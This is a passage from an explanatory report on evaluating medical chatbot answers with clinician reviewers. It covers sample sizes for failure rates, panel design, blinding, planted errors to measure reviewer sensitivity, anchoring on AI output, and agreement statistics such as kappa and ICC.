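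When there are no failures, a simpler calculation will do. If the true failure rate is *r*, the chance of *n* sound answers in a row is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce such a run 5% of the time is

*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If reviewers find no failures in 22 answers, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 13%. With no failures in 300 answers, it could be as high as 1%. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 takes 3,000 answers with no failures. One failure in 300 answers raises the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

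Small samples are common, and conclusions often ignore their size. Chen and colleagues found that at least a quarter of the studies they reviewed had samples smaller than 30, and even 30 perfect answers are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, a November 2026 study of advice about a wrist injury, examined 11 answers from each of four chatbots. It found no inaccurate statements from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity, and no potentially harmful advice from any of the four. These results are encouraging, but 11 answers without a failure from one chatbot are still compatible with a failure rate of 24%.

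Investigators often skip this arithmetic. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, cites a count in which only 16% of over 400 papers presenting AI tests reported any statistics. His software does not report statistics for fewer than 15 cases. He also warns against using the bootstrap for samples under 100. This popular method estimates uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing samples from the existing results, so if those results contain no failures, the redrawn samples won't either.

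### Asking the same question more than once

Fowler's heart grade moved between F and B as he repeated his question, so reviewing one answer per question can give a false picture of a system. This matters when a condition is dangerous, because a system that gets the urgency right nine times in ten is much less safe than one that always does. The wording of a question can also change the answer. Diekmann, Fensore and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Safety of Large Language Models for Patient-facing Medical Question Answering*, proposed generating several versions of a patient's question to see whether rephrasing alone makes the answers inconsistent or unsafe.

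Counting repeated answers to the same question as new cases makes an accuracy estimate look more precise than it is. Suppose investigators ask ten chest-pain questions ten times each, and the system gives the right advice every time on nine questions and the wrong advice every time on the tenth. Treating the 100 answers as separate cases gives a confidence interval for accuracy of about 83% to 94%. But the investigators have tested only ten questions, and nine correct out of ten gives an interval of about 60% to 98%.

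Real systems fall between this extreme and full independence, where one answer would not help predict the next. Miller considers a test whose questions range evenly from ones the model always gets wrong to ones it always gets right. Asking each question twice removes a third of the variance, the statistical measure of noise in the score, and asking four times removes half. No number of repeats can remove more than two thirds, because the remaining noise comes from which questions happened to be in the test. In his example, asking 100 questions ten times each gives the same precision as asking 250 questions once. Doctors would have to read 1,000 answers, and an analyst who treated those as 1,000 separate cases would report an error margin half as large as it should be.

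Miller also measured the effect on real tests of Anthropic's models. The correct margin was three times the naive one for a test that asks many questions about each passage of text, and 1.9 times for a mathematics test that repeats each question in several languages. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations understate standard errors, from which these margins are calculated, by 40% to 60%. The remedy is to treat each question, with all its repeats and paraphrases, as one unit. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, does this by resampling related answers as a group. Bowyer and colleagues found that even this correction fails with very few questions, and the only good solution is to add more.

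The way investigators run a test can also make answers related. For *Artificial Intelligence in Patient Education*, researchers put 15 questions about penile implant surgery to GPT-4 in a single conversation to imitate a real patient. GPT-4 wrote each new answer with the earlier ones as input, so a misunderstanding in the second might carry through to the fifteenth. Seven urologists rated all 15 answers. Their 105 ratings give more information about each answer than one doctor's would, but they cover only one conversation.

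### How many cases a comparison needs

Comparing two systems takes more cases than most people expect, because both error rates are uncertain. In the wrist study, Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash each gave four inaccurate answers out of 11, while ChatGPT 5.5 gave none. The difference between ChatGPT and either of the others could be due to chance. If two equally good systems made four errors between them in 22 answers, one system would make all four about 9% of the time.

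The number of questions needed depends mostly on the size of the gap. The table gives the approximate number needed to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap and a 5% chance of reporting one when none exists.

| True failure rates | Different questions for each system (number per system) | Same questions for both systems |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | 200 | 140 |
| 10% and 5% | 430 | 310 |
| 10% and 7% | 1,350 | 950 |
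| 10% and 9% | 13,500 | 9,450 |

Halving the gap to be detected roughly quadruples the number of questions needed. Using slightly different assumptions, Miller calculates a similar figure of 969 questions to detect a gap of three percentage points.

The numbers in the last column are smaller because some questions are hard for every system. If both systems answer the same questions, investigators can compare them question by question, and an unusually hard set lowers both scores. The size of the reduction depends on how strongly the two systems' failures are correlated. The table assumes a correlation of 0.3, where 0 means no connection and 1 means that they always fail together. Draelos and colleagues found correlations between 0.26 and 0.38 for their four chatbots. All four gave acceptable answers to 80 of the 222 questions, and all four failed on nine, including "How do you treat hypothermia?"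 and "Can you breastfeed with HIV?"

Draelos and colleagues did not use this advantage. They gave every chatbot the same questions but compared the totals with a test designed for separate sets. By that test, the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet (48 problematic answers, 21.6%) and GPT-4o (70, or 31.5%) could be due to chance. The *p*-value, the probability of a gap at least that large between two equally good systems, was 0.11 after a correction for making six comparisons. Miller's formula for paired questions, with the correlations the paper reports, lowers it to between about 0.015 and 0.035, below the usual threshold of 0.05. The data therefore probably show that Claude did better than GPT-4o on these questions.

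Tiller and colleagues found no significant difference in overall quality among their five chatbots, but this is weak evidence that the chatbots were equally good. If each system answered a different set of 50 questions and failure rates were near 50%, a study could reliably detect only gaps of about 28 percentage points or more. Using the same 50 prompts for all five makes smaller gaps easier to detect, but the study could still easily have missed a ten-point difference.

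Doctors' time usually limits all these numbers. Draelos and colleagues chose to cover more questions with one doctor for each, rather than have two or three doctors read each answer to a smaller set. The same doctor read all four chatbots' answers to a question, so a strict doctor marked all four down and the comparison between chatbots stayed fair. But the rates themselves still depended on how strict the doctors were. If stricter doctors had read the same 888 answers, all four percentages would have been higher.

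## Choosing the reviewers and what they see

Two panels of doctors can read the same answers and find different error rates. Investigators therefore have to decide who will review the answers, what to ask on the rating form, and how much to tell the reviewers about where each answer came from.

Most published studies have used small panels of similar clinicians. Of the 71 studies in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, 47 used five or fewer evaluators, including 22 that used only one or two. In 51, all the evaluators were clinicians from the same specialty. Five used clinicians from several specialties, and nine combined clinicians with other people, such as patients or students.

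Tam and colleagues found some of the smallest panels where mistakes could do the most harm. Studies of clinical decision support, where a system advises on diagnosis or treatment, had a median of two evaluators and 22 outputs, compared with four evaluators and 48 outputs in patient education. They suggest this is because decision support requires more highly qualified reviewers, who are harder to recruit. That may well be right, but 22 outputs are too few to rule out even a fairly common error.

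### How many reviewers

Adding a reviewer reduces the influence of any one doctor's quirks and gives the panel another chance to notice an error, but the same time could be used to review more cases. Tam and colleagues found that studies with more evaluators tended to evaluate fewer outputs.

Suppose the investigators in the chest-pain review can pay three doctors for 300 readings. If each answer gets one reading, the review covers 300 answers but can't show how often the doctors disagree. If all three doctors read every answer, it covers only 100. A sensible compromise is to have all three read the same 50 answers and divide another 150 among themselves. That covers 200 answers, and the shared 50 show how strict each doctor is compared with the others.

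### Specialty, seniority and country

Non-specialists and junior trainees are more likely to agree with an AI system's wrong answers, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. People also defer to a system more when its output is hard to check independently. Both findings favour specialists as reviewers. But a panel of only cardiologists may attribute all chest tightness to the heart, when the cause could also be asthma or anaemia. Family doctors see patients with all of these conditions and know whether someone can get an appointment the next day. For questions from the general public, a mixed panel is probably better, although its members will disagree more.

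One experiment gives some idea of how much seniority helps. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays). Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the system and made 12 of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
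|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience more than doubled the share of correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong, but even the very experienced readers got more than half of those mammograms wrong. When the suggestion was right, the three groups performed almost identically. Investigators who test reviewers on mostly correct answers may therefore be unable to tell careful reviewers from deferential ones. The experiment used images, and reviewers of written advice may behave differently.

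A reviewer's country matters because medical advice differs between countries. Advising a healthy 42-year-old woman to book a routine mammogram follows current US advice, but England's screening programme does not invite women until they are about 50. An English panel might reasonably fail an answer that an American panel would pass. Tam and colleagues found that studies of tools for clinicians mostly recruited evaluators within one institution, so the panel may also share local habits. Recruiting reviewers from many countries would reduce this problem, but investigators would then have to specify which country's guidelines apply to each case. Otherwise, some disagreements would only reflect where the reviewers work.

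### Independence from the developer and from the questions

A developer's own doctors know the product and can start work immediately, but they have a reason to approve doubtful answers. If they also wrote example answers for the system's training, their approval partly measures how well the system learned to produce answers they like. Hiring outside doctors helps less if the developer can drop the strict ones after a trial round, or can decide whether to publish after seeing the results.

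Academic reviewers can also be too close to a study. In Goodman, Patrinely and colleagues' *Accuracy and Reliability of Chatbot Responses to Physician Questions* (2023), the doctors who wrote the questions also graded the answers. Thirty-three physicians in 17 specialties wrote 284 questions, labelled each one easy, medium or hard, and scored ChatGPT's answers from 1 (completely incorrect) to 6 (completely correct). The median score was 5.5 and the mean was 4.8. The study mostly used GPT-3.5, with GPT-4 for a subset, and OpenAI has since replaced both models.

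There is a good argument for this design, since the doctor who writes a question knows exactly what it asks and usually knows the field. But a doctor who has to grade the answer will tend to choose a question she can already answer. The review then leaves out questions she would have had to look up, and a mistaken belief of hers can affect both the question and the grade. The difficulty labels also poorly predicted how well ChatGPT would score, with a mean of 5.0 for easy questions and 4.6 for hard ones.

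Investigators can keep most of the advantage by dividing the work. The doctor who writes a question also lists what a good answer must contain, with a source for each point, before seeing any output from the system. A different doctor then grades the system's answer.

Goodman and colleagues also repeated the question or regraded the answer for 34 of the 36 questions that had scored 2 or less, and the median score rose from 2 to 4 within about two weeks. They describe this as improvement over time. As with Fowler's repeated prompts, some of the rise would have happened without any change in ChatGPT, because only low-scoring answers were retested.

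### Scales, rubrics and separate ratings

The two most common rating forms are Likert scales and rubrics. A Likert scale is a short set of numbered, labeled options, like the six that Goodman and colleagues used. In the review of 71 studies, 24 used a five-point Likert scale and 23 used scoring criteria the researchers wrote themselves.

A Likert scale is quick to use and lets a doctor rate an answer somewhere between "wrong" and "right". However, doctors may not agree where "mostly correct" ends and "almost completely correct" begins, and some of the 71 studies reported this difficulty. Average scores can also hide dangerous answers. A system that scores 5 out of 6 on each of 100 answers has a mean of 5, but so does a system that scores 6 on 80 answers and 1 on the other 20, which is completely wrong one time in five. Investigators should therefore report how many answers received each score,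 and decide before the review which scores count as failures.

A rubric replaces a general impression with specific checks. For the man on the stairs, these might be that the answer mentions his heart as a possible cause, tells him to see a doctor within a day or so, and tells him to call an ambulance for pain at rest. Reviewers are less likely to overlook a missing warning if the form lists it. But a rubric covers only what its author foresaw. An answer could meet all three criteria and also suggest trying a neighbour's heart tablets, so a rubric needs an open question at the end, such as "Is anything else in this answer wrong or dangerous?"

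On either kind of form, investigators should ask about correctness, completeness, harm and tone separately. The table shows how the cardiologist might judge the reply from the chest-pain review on each of these.

| Rating | Question on the form | Judgement of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Is anything in the answer wrong? | The explanation is right, but two weeks is too long to wait |
| Completeness | Does it leave out anything that would change what the patient does? | It does not tell him to avoid hard exertion until a doctor has seen him |
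| Harm | If he follows the advice, what could happen, and how likely is it? | He could have a heart attack while waiting, which is unlikely but could kill him |
| Tone | Would he understand it and feel respected? | It is clear and calm |

One overall score for "quality" would let the calm tone make up for the dangerous delay. Even separate ratings help only if everyone understands the terms in the same way. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* found that "usefulness" meant relevance in some studies, completeness in others and clarity in others. One scale that Tam and colleagues quote gives its top grade, "absolutely reliable", only to answers that take all their information from verified scientific sources and contain nothing inaccurate or incomplete. A correct answer without a source and an answer with a false drug dose would both miss that grade,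 though the false dose is much more dangerous to a patient.

Harm gets too little attention, even though one sentence can make a largely accurate answer dangerous. Of the 71 studies, 56 rated some form of accuracy, but only 12 assessed whether an answer could cause harm, and one assessed whether it gave suitable warnings.

Patients can judge better than doctors how comprehensible or empathetic an answer is, because they read it without medical training. Some studies still asked clinicians to rate these qualities. In a 2023 study by Singhal and colleagues, which Tam's team cites, five people in India without a medical background judged how helpful the answers were, while experts rated the medical content.

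### What blinding prevents and where it fails

A doctor who distrusts chatbots may reject advice that she would accept from a colleague, and an enthusiast may do the opposite. Blinding prevents this if reviewers can't tell where each answer came from. Investigators remove statements that reveal the source, put the answers in random order and give them neutral labels. They should also hide which version of a system wrote each answer, because reviewers may expect the newer one to be better.

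Only 41 of the 142 studies in Tam and colleagues' review (29%) stated that they had blinded their evaluators. Another 20 had not blinded them, and 80 gave no information. Some of those 80 may have tested a single AI system and so had no other source to hide. Even then, investigators could have mixed in answers by doctors so that reviewers could not assume a machine had written everything.

Removing "I'm an artificial intelligence" from an answer doesn't remove its style, so reviewers may still recognize it as AI writing. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* includes a study by Kaur and colleagues in which 49 health professionals read ten messages by GPT-3.5 and ten by doctors. They correctly identified 73% of the AI messages but mistook half of the doctors' messages for AI writing. Overall, they were right about 61.5% of the time, compared with 50%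 for guessing, so the blinding was imperfect.

Investigators can measure how well reviewers can tell who wrote each answer by asking them to guess at the end. Giving all answers the same length and layout makes guessing harder, but shortening an answer may remove an error or a warning, and then the panel is no longer reviewing what a patient would receive. For a claim about a real product, it is usually better to leave the text unchanged and report how often reviewers guessed correctly.

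### Preferring an answer is not checking it

Asking blinded reviewers which answer they prefer can be very different from checking accuracy, as a well-known early study shows. *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023) used 195 randomly drawn questions that people had posted on a Reddit forum in October 2022 and that a verified physician had answered. In December 2022, the researchers put the same questions to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Three licensed health professionals from a small team read each pair of answers without knowing who had written which, chose the better one, and rated both for quality and empathy.

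The evaluators preferred the chatbot's answer in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. They rated 78.5% of its answers good or very good, compared with 22.1% of the physicians' answers. The study's strengths include randomly drawn questions, three readers for each pair of answers and a serious attempt at blinding. But Ayers and colleagues state that the evaluators did not assess the chatbot's answers for accuracy or made-up information, so the study provides no error rate for ChatGPT, even though its evaluators were clinicians.

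In one of the published examples, someone had swallowed a toothpick and asked about the risk of dying. ChatGPT replied that, without symptoms, it was safe to assume that the toothpick had passed through the digestive system, but a lack of symptoms doesn't establish that. The physician wrote that after a few hours the toothpick had probably reached the intestines, and that the person should go to an emergency room if a stomach ache developed and mention the toothpick there. All three evaluators preferred ChatGPT's answer, and they rated its quality 4.67 out of 5 on average, against 3.33 for the physician's.

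In another example, someone had hit their head on a metal bar. The evaluators rated the physician's information slightly higher than the chatbot's (4.67 against 4.33), yet all three preferred the chatbot's answer, probably because it scored 4.67 for empathy and the physician's scored 2.33. A preference reflects everything a reader likes about an answer, so readers can prefer the one with weaker medical content. Preferences are also relative, so a reader who has to choose between two answers may prefer one even when both are wrong.

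Length probably contributed to the preference for ChatGPT too. Its answers averaged 211 words, while those of the physicians, who were volunteers on a public forum, averaged 52. The preference fell from 78.6% to 71.4% when the comparison included only physicians' answers of above-median length, and to 62.0% for the longest quarter. Longer answers may also have been better, so this does not isolate the effect of length, but it suggests that the overall preference partly reflects how briefly the volunteers wrote. The evaluators also co-authored the study, which Ayers and colleagues acknowledge could have biased them. They could probably often tell which answers were the chatbot's because those were so much longer.

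Kaur and colleagues' results show the benefit of asking separate questions. Their raters scored GPT-3.5's messages significantly higher than the doctors' for empathy and readability, but found no significant difference in accuracy or relevance. If the form had asked only which message was better, raters might have chosen GPT-3.5's for empathy and readability alone, and the study's readers might have taken that as evidence about the quality of its medical advice.

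### Planting errors to test the panel

Investigators can plant errors to estimate how many their reviewers miss, which even a well-designed form doesn't show. They alter some of the answers they have checked against good sources, for instance by changing a drug dose, adding a medicine that interacts badly with one the patient already takes, or deleting the advice to call an ambulance. Then they mix the altered answers with the others without telling the reviewers which ones they changed. The share of planted errors that the reviewers flag is an estimate of the panel's sensitivity, which investigators can later use to correct the error rate.

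A handful of planted errors is too few to measure a reviewer's sensitivity precisely. Even with 30, a reviewer who catches 20 has an estimated sensitivity of 67%, with a 95% interval from about 49% to 81%. The planted errors should also resemble the system's real ones, because a tenfold overdose is much easier to spot than advice that is a little too relaxed. The best errors to plant may be real mistakes by the same system, found in earlier testing. Investigators should count omissions separately, since reviewers miss them more easily.

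Investigators must also measure specificity, because a reviewer who flags everything would catch every planted error. They can estimate it from the answers they did not alter. If a reviewer flags one of these, the investigators should recheck it before counting it as a false alarm, because she may have found an error they missed.

Biro and colleagues used this method on a small scale in a simulation of a doctor's inbox, where four of the 18 AI drafts were faulty. According to PCMED Project, the 20 doctors missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts on average, a sensitivity of about 33%. Only one doctor dealt with all four, yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

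The reviewers sent only 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, so they must have edited roughly another quarter and left the error in place. A hospital that treats edits as proof of careful checking would wrongly count those drafts as carefully checked.

More reviewers would not necessarily have helped. Each of the four errors got past at least 13 of the 20 doctors, so a majority vote of all 20 would have passed every faulty draft. Majority voting improves sensitivity only when each reviewer catches more than half of the errors. If three reviewers each catch a third of the errors, independently of one another, a majority vote catches only 26%, fewer than one reviewer alone. If a single flag is enough to fail an answer, the panel catches 70%, but it also fails every sound answer that any of the three objects to.

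A validation panel should do better than 33% because its task is to look for mistakes, and four errors are too few to represent all the ways a draft can go wrong. Still, the simulation is a strong reason for investigators to measure their own panel's sensitivity rather than assume it is close to 100%.

### How an AI answer can steer its reviewer

Reviewers miss errors partly because an AI answer can influence the judgement they use to assess it. This is a form of anchoring, in which a person's estimate stays close to the first one they see. A reviewer who reads a fluent argument that a patient has heartburn may stop looking for signs of heart disease.

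The randomised trial of GPT-4o suggestions with deliberate errors is good evidence of this influence, because doctors were randomly assigned to the group that could see faulty advice. NEJM Clinician reports that the physicians had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT. About 70% in each group consulted it, and the group with faulty suggestions still scored lower. The course may have reduced the effect of the errors, but it did not eliminate it. The comparison appears to include the doctors who never consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger than the difference between the groups.

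*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI advice made diagnoses significantly less accurate than they were without AI. The same review reports that showing people a system's reasons does not reliably protect them from wrong recommendations and sometimes increases their trust in them. Investigators therefore shouldn't expect reviewers to become more critical just because the form displays the model's explanation.

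A better safeguard is to give reviewers only the patient's question and have them write down how urgent the case is and what a good answer must contain before they see the system's answer. This takes longer, so the panel will cover fewer cases. Investigators could use this method for a random half of the answers and compare the results. If reviewers find noticeably more errors in that half, anchoring is probably making them miss errors in the other half.

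### When doctors cannot improve the answer

*HealthBench*, OpenAI's 2025 test based on criteria that physicians wrote, raises a harder problem. Physicians who were given AI models' answers and tried to write better ones succeeded with answers from older models but not with those from newer ones. The newer models included o3 and GPT-4.1, which OpenAI has since replaced.

On the optimistic reading, the newer answers were so good that the physicians had little to add. HealthBench supports this to some extent, since o3 and GPT-4.1 often gave better answers than physicians working without AI. Doctors may well be unable to improve an answer that is better than the one they would have written.

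But the newer answers probably still had room for improvement. On the full test o3 earned 60%, so its answers fell well short of what physicians had asked for. When HealthBench counted only the worst of 16 attempts at each question, o3's score dropped by a third. Some of the missing points may have been for details that a busy doctor would sensibly leave out, but it is unlikely that all of them were.

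The pessimistic reading is that the physicians anchored on fluent answers and overlooked what was wrong or missing, and that they could improve the older answers because those had more obvious faults. As a model improves, more of its remaining errors may be the kind that doctors miss. The mammogram experiment and Biro's simulation both make this plausible, although neither used the newer models.

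The physicians may also have corrected some errors and introduced others, so their average score did not change. Medical Economics, a magazine for doctors, describes research on "algorithm aversion", the tendency to override a computer's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. This tendency is strongest among highly trained experts. The magazine also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did not outperform medical AI alone.

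HealthBench's result may not extend to a doctor's own patients. In HealthBench the physicians knew no more about the patient than the model did, whereas a family doctor may remember that this patient stopped taking her tablets last winter. Dartmouth describes a 2026 study of 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care doctors, whose researchers report that correcting an AI draft may take doctors longer than writing the reply themselves. One of the researchers, Sarah Preum, says AI "can sound like a doctor but not think like one". Doctors evidently still find plenty to change when they know things the system doesn't.

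On either reading of HealthBench, a single doctor's approval is weaker evidence about a newer model than about an older one, because the doctor either knows less than the model or overlooks its remaining errors. To help find out which explanation is right, researchers could insert known mistakes into a new model's answers and ask physicians to improve them. If the physicians corrected nearly all the mistakes but still could not raise the scores of the unaltered answers, that would support the optimistic reading. If they left most of the mistakes in place, their failure to improve the original answers would be weak evidence of how good those answers were.

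## Measuring how far reviewers agree

If two doctors independently fail the same answers, a third with similar training would probably fail most of them too. If they fail different ones, the error rate depends partly on who was on the panel. Investigators usually report agreement as a percentage, a kappa or an intraclass correlation (ICC), and the same ratings can look excellent on one measure and poor on another.

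### Percent agreement and kappa

Percent agreement, written *p*ₒ, is the number of answers to which two reviewers give the same label, divided by the number they both rated. Suppose the two family doctors in the chest-pain review each pass or fail 100 answers:

| | Second doctor passes | Second doctor fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor passes | 90 | 4 | 94 |
| First doctor fails | 4 | 2 | 6 |
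| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

They agree on 92 answers, so *p*ₒ is 92%. But they would have agreed on nearly as many without reading anything. If each doctor had failed six answers drawn by lot, both would pass an answer 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.4% of the time and both would fail it 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.4% of the time. Agreement by chance, *p*ₑ, is therefore about 88.7%. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, is the share of the remaining possible agreement that the reviewers achieved:

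κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.920 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) ≈ 0.29

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

Kappa is so low here because errors are rare. When both doctors pass almost everything, chance agreement is close to 90%. That leaves 11 points for agreement above chance, and the eight split answers remove most of them. If the doctors had passed 46 answers together, failed 46 together and split on the same eight, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.84.

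The low kappa is informative for a safety review, although some researchers consider kappa unfair to people who review a good system. They add an adjusted version called PABAK, which is 2*p*ₒ − 1 and gives 0.84 for both sets of ratings. In the set with the low kappa, each doctor failed six answers, but only two were the same, so when one doctor fails an answer, the other fails it only a third of the time. A developer who asked each doctor which answers to fix would get two very different lists. The 92% agreement mostly reflects the 90 answers that both doctors passed.

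A kappa based on so few failures is also imprecise. If the doctors had agreed on four of the eight split answers, passing two and failing two, agreement would have risen only from 92% to 96%, but kappa from 0.29 to 0.65. Investigators should therefore publish the whole table of passes and failures, which takes up little space and lets readers calculate any measure.

Percent agreement is easy to understand and works reasonably well when both labels are common. Kappa suits two reviewers who choose between categories. If the categories have an order, such as "today", "this week" and "no need to see a doctor", a weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. With more than two reviewers, investigators can average kappa over all the pairs or use Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement and allows for missing ratings.

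### Agreement on numerical scores

The usual measure of agreement for scores, such as Likert ratings, is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It splits the variance in the scores into three parts: real differences between the answers (*A*), differences in how lenient the reviewers are (*R*), and everything else (*E*), such as one doctor's dislike of one answer.

ICC = *A* / (*A* + *R* + *E*)

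If *A* is 0.6, *R* is 0.1 and *E* is 0.5, the ICC is 0.5, so half the variation in the scores comes from differences between the answers.

This kind of ICC is stricter than a correlation. If one doctor always scores two points lower than another, their scores correlate perfectly, but the ICC falls because the gap counts as disagreement. When every reviewer rates every system and the investigators only want to rank the systems, they can use a version that leaves out *R*.

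The ICC also depends on how much the answers differ. Reviewers who agree closely can get a low figure if all the answers are about equally good, because then *A* is close to zero. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) shows the same weakness in alpha. Four raters judged, day by day, what stage each of several chatbots had reached in recognising a user's delusions. Alpha was 0.84 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose behaviour changed over time. It was below zero for four chatbots that never left the first stage, although the raters agreed about these four more than about any others.

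### One reviewer or a panel average

If investigators average the scores of *k* reviewers, individual quirks partly cancel out. *R* and *E* shrink to 1/*k* of their size while *A* stays the same, so the average is more reliable than any one reviewer's scores. The Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, gives the reliability of the average from that of a single reviewer, *r*:

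reliability of the average = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If *r* is 0.5, averaging two reviewers gives 0.67 and averaging five gives 0.83.

Papers label the single-reviewer figure ICC(2,1) and the figure for the average ICC(2,*k*). The delusion study reports both. For its main rating, the ICC was 0.820 for one rater and 0.948 for the average of four. For the rating of how the chatbots interpreted the user's situation, the figures were 0.512 and 0.807. A reader who saw only the 0.807 might think that one rater's scores would be reliable enough on their own.

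Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, report only the higher kind of figure. They collected reports on 60 real outpatient cases from 60 practising physicians and from 16 models available in September 2025, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. Five senior specialists, who did not know who or what had written each report, scored nine aspects of it from 1 to 5. The ICCs for the five-person average ranged from 0.748 to 0.940. Turning the Spearman-Brown formula round gives the reliability of one specialist:

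*r* = average's reliability / (*k* − (*k* − 1) × average's reliability)

| What the specialists scored | Average of five (reported) | One specialist (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Western diagnosis | 0.940 | 0.76 |
| Medical advice | 0.904 | 0.65 |
| Prescription | 0.870 | 0.57 |
| Instructions for use | 0.748 | 0.37 |

Xie and colleagues call the scoring highly reliable overall. That description is fair for the averages they used to compare models with physicians, but it would be badly wrong for a clinic that wanted one specialist to check the instructions on each prescription, because well over half of the variation in one specialist's scores did not come from differences between the reports.

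Even the 0.748 for instructions overstates how far the specialists agreed. The figure was 0.645 within the models' reports and 0.643 within the physicians', or about 0.27 for one specialist in both cases. The pooled figure is higher because several models scored more than a point above the physicians, and that gap adds to *A*. A similar effect may explain why the specialists appeared to agree more about the models' Western diagnoses (0.957) than about the physicians' (0.824). The models ranged from very good to very poor (one gave the same traditional diagnosis in 42 of the 60 cases), which made them easy to tell apart.

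The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, so a false belief that all five specialists share makes the panel look more reliable than it is.

### Ten physicians with the answer in front of them

Clinicians reviewing answers might disagree much less if the answers were short and they could see the right one. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, from July 2026, tested something close to this with a new set of questions called MedQADE. The questions come from flashcards that German medical students use to prepare for exams, and each has one gap to fill, usually with a word or a short term. In December 2025, five small or fast models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, filled the gaps. Ten physicians then marked answers to 200 of the questions as correct or incorrect, with the flashcard's answer on the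 screen as guidance, and abstained if they lacked the expertise.

The physicians' mean kappa over all 45 pairs was 0.612, below the 0.7 that Tam and colleagues gave as an example of a sensible target. On average, two physicians agreed on 84.1% of answers, so they disagreed on about one in six, even with a one-word answer and a reference answer beside it. Judging a short answer still requires some interpretation. For example, the physicians were told to fail "0" as the blood group of a universal donor, because only 0 negative is right, but to pass a correct synonym or a more specific term. Agreement was probably lower because the physicians worked without discussing cases or practising together, and because the researchers deliberately chose many questions where none of the models reproduced the flashcard's wording.

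MedQADE also shows the effect of a lopsided mix of labels in real data. Physicians agreed on 89.1% of the answers by Gemma 3 4B, the weakest model, and on 82.9% of those by the larger Gemma 3 27B. Yet kappa was lower for the 4B model, at 0.618 against 0.656. Only 13.6% of its answers were correct, so two physicians would often have agreed by chance that an answer was wrong. The arithmetic is the same as in the chest-pain example, although the rare label there was "fail" rather than "pass".

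Agreement depended far more on what the physicians had to judge. Alpha was 0.598 when they rated correctness but 0.208 when they rated how difficult each question was. Many investigators report results for "easy" and "hard" cases, and they should check that the physicians agree on which cases are which.

### Where the disagreement in HealthBench comes from

Real medical advice is longer than a flashcard answer and has no single right wording. *HealthBench* tests models on 5,000 health conversations, with more than 48,000 criteria written by 262 physicians from 60 countries. Each criterion carries points, which are negative for things a good answer should avoid. A language model grades each answer one criterion at a time, and the score is the points earned divided by the total positive points available.

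The documentation gives the example of a woman with diabetes who is afraid of needles and whose doctor wants her to start insulin. An answer earns 5 points for explaining why she needs it, 7 for safety monitoring, 6 for addressing her fear and 4 for telling her to consult her doctor about doses, and loses 8 for inventing clinical information. An answer that ignored her fear and invented a fact, but did everything else, would score (5 + 7 + 4 − 8) / 22, or 36%. About a third of all the criteria concern accuracy, and the rest cover completeness, communication and other qualities, so a score of 60% does not mean that 60% of the answers were correct.

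To check the grader, OpenAI had 186 physicians apply 34 criteria that recur across many conversations, which produced 60,896 judgements. Borgohain and Mariathas used these judgements to find that physicians split on 22.5% of cases. A case is one answer paired with one criterion, and 94.1% of cases had exactly two physicians. Since the physicians judged the criterion met 77% of the time, chance alone would have produced about 65% agreement, so kappa is roughly 0.38. That is well below the 0.612 in MedQADE, although OpenAI's physicians had a written criterion for every judgement.

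Borgohain and Mariathas then divided the variance in the met/not-met labels by source. The physician's identity explained 2.4% of it and the criterion 15.8%. Neither explained the remaining 81.8%, which they interpret mainly as noise from physicians reacting differently to particular cases and from the same physician judging differently on different days.

This overstates the noise, because their model has no term for the case. If every physician agrees that one answer meets a criterion and another doesn't, the difference between the two answers still counts toward the 81.8%. Their figures allow a rough correction. For yes/no labels, the variance that comes from disagreement within a case is half the probability that two judgements of the case differ. About 22% of pairs differed, so this variance is 0.11 out of a total of 0.18, or about 61%. Subtracting the 2.4% attributed to physicians leaves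 about 58% for other kinds of disagreement. Disagreement therefore accounts for about 58 of the 81.8 percentage points, and the remaining 23 or so, more than a quarter, reflect differences between answers that the physicians agreed on.

### Adding, replacing and retesting reviewers

The level of agreement seems to depend little on which doctors investigators recruit, as the 2.4% suggests. Borgohain and Mariathas identified seven physicians who were unusually strict or lenient, and removing their votes changed the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points.

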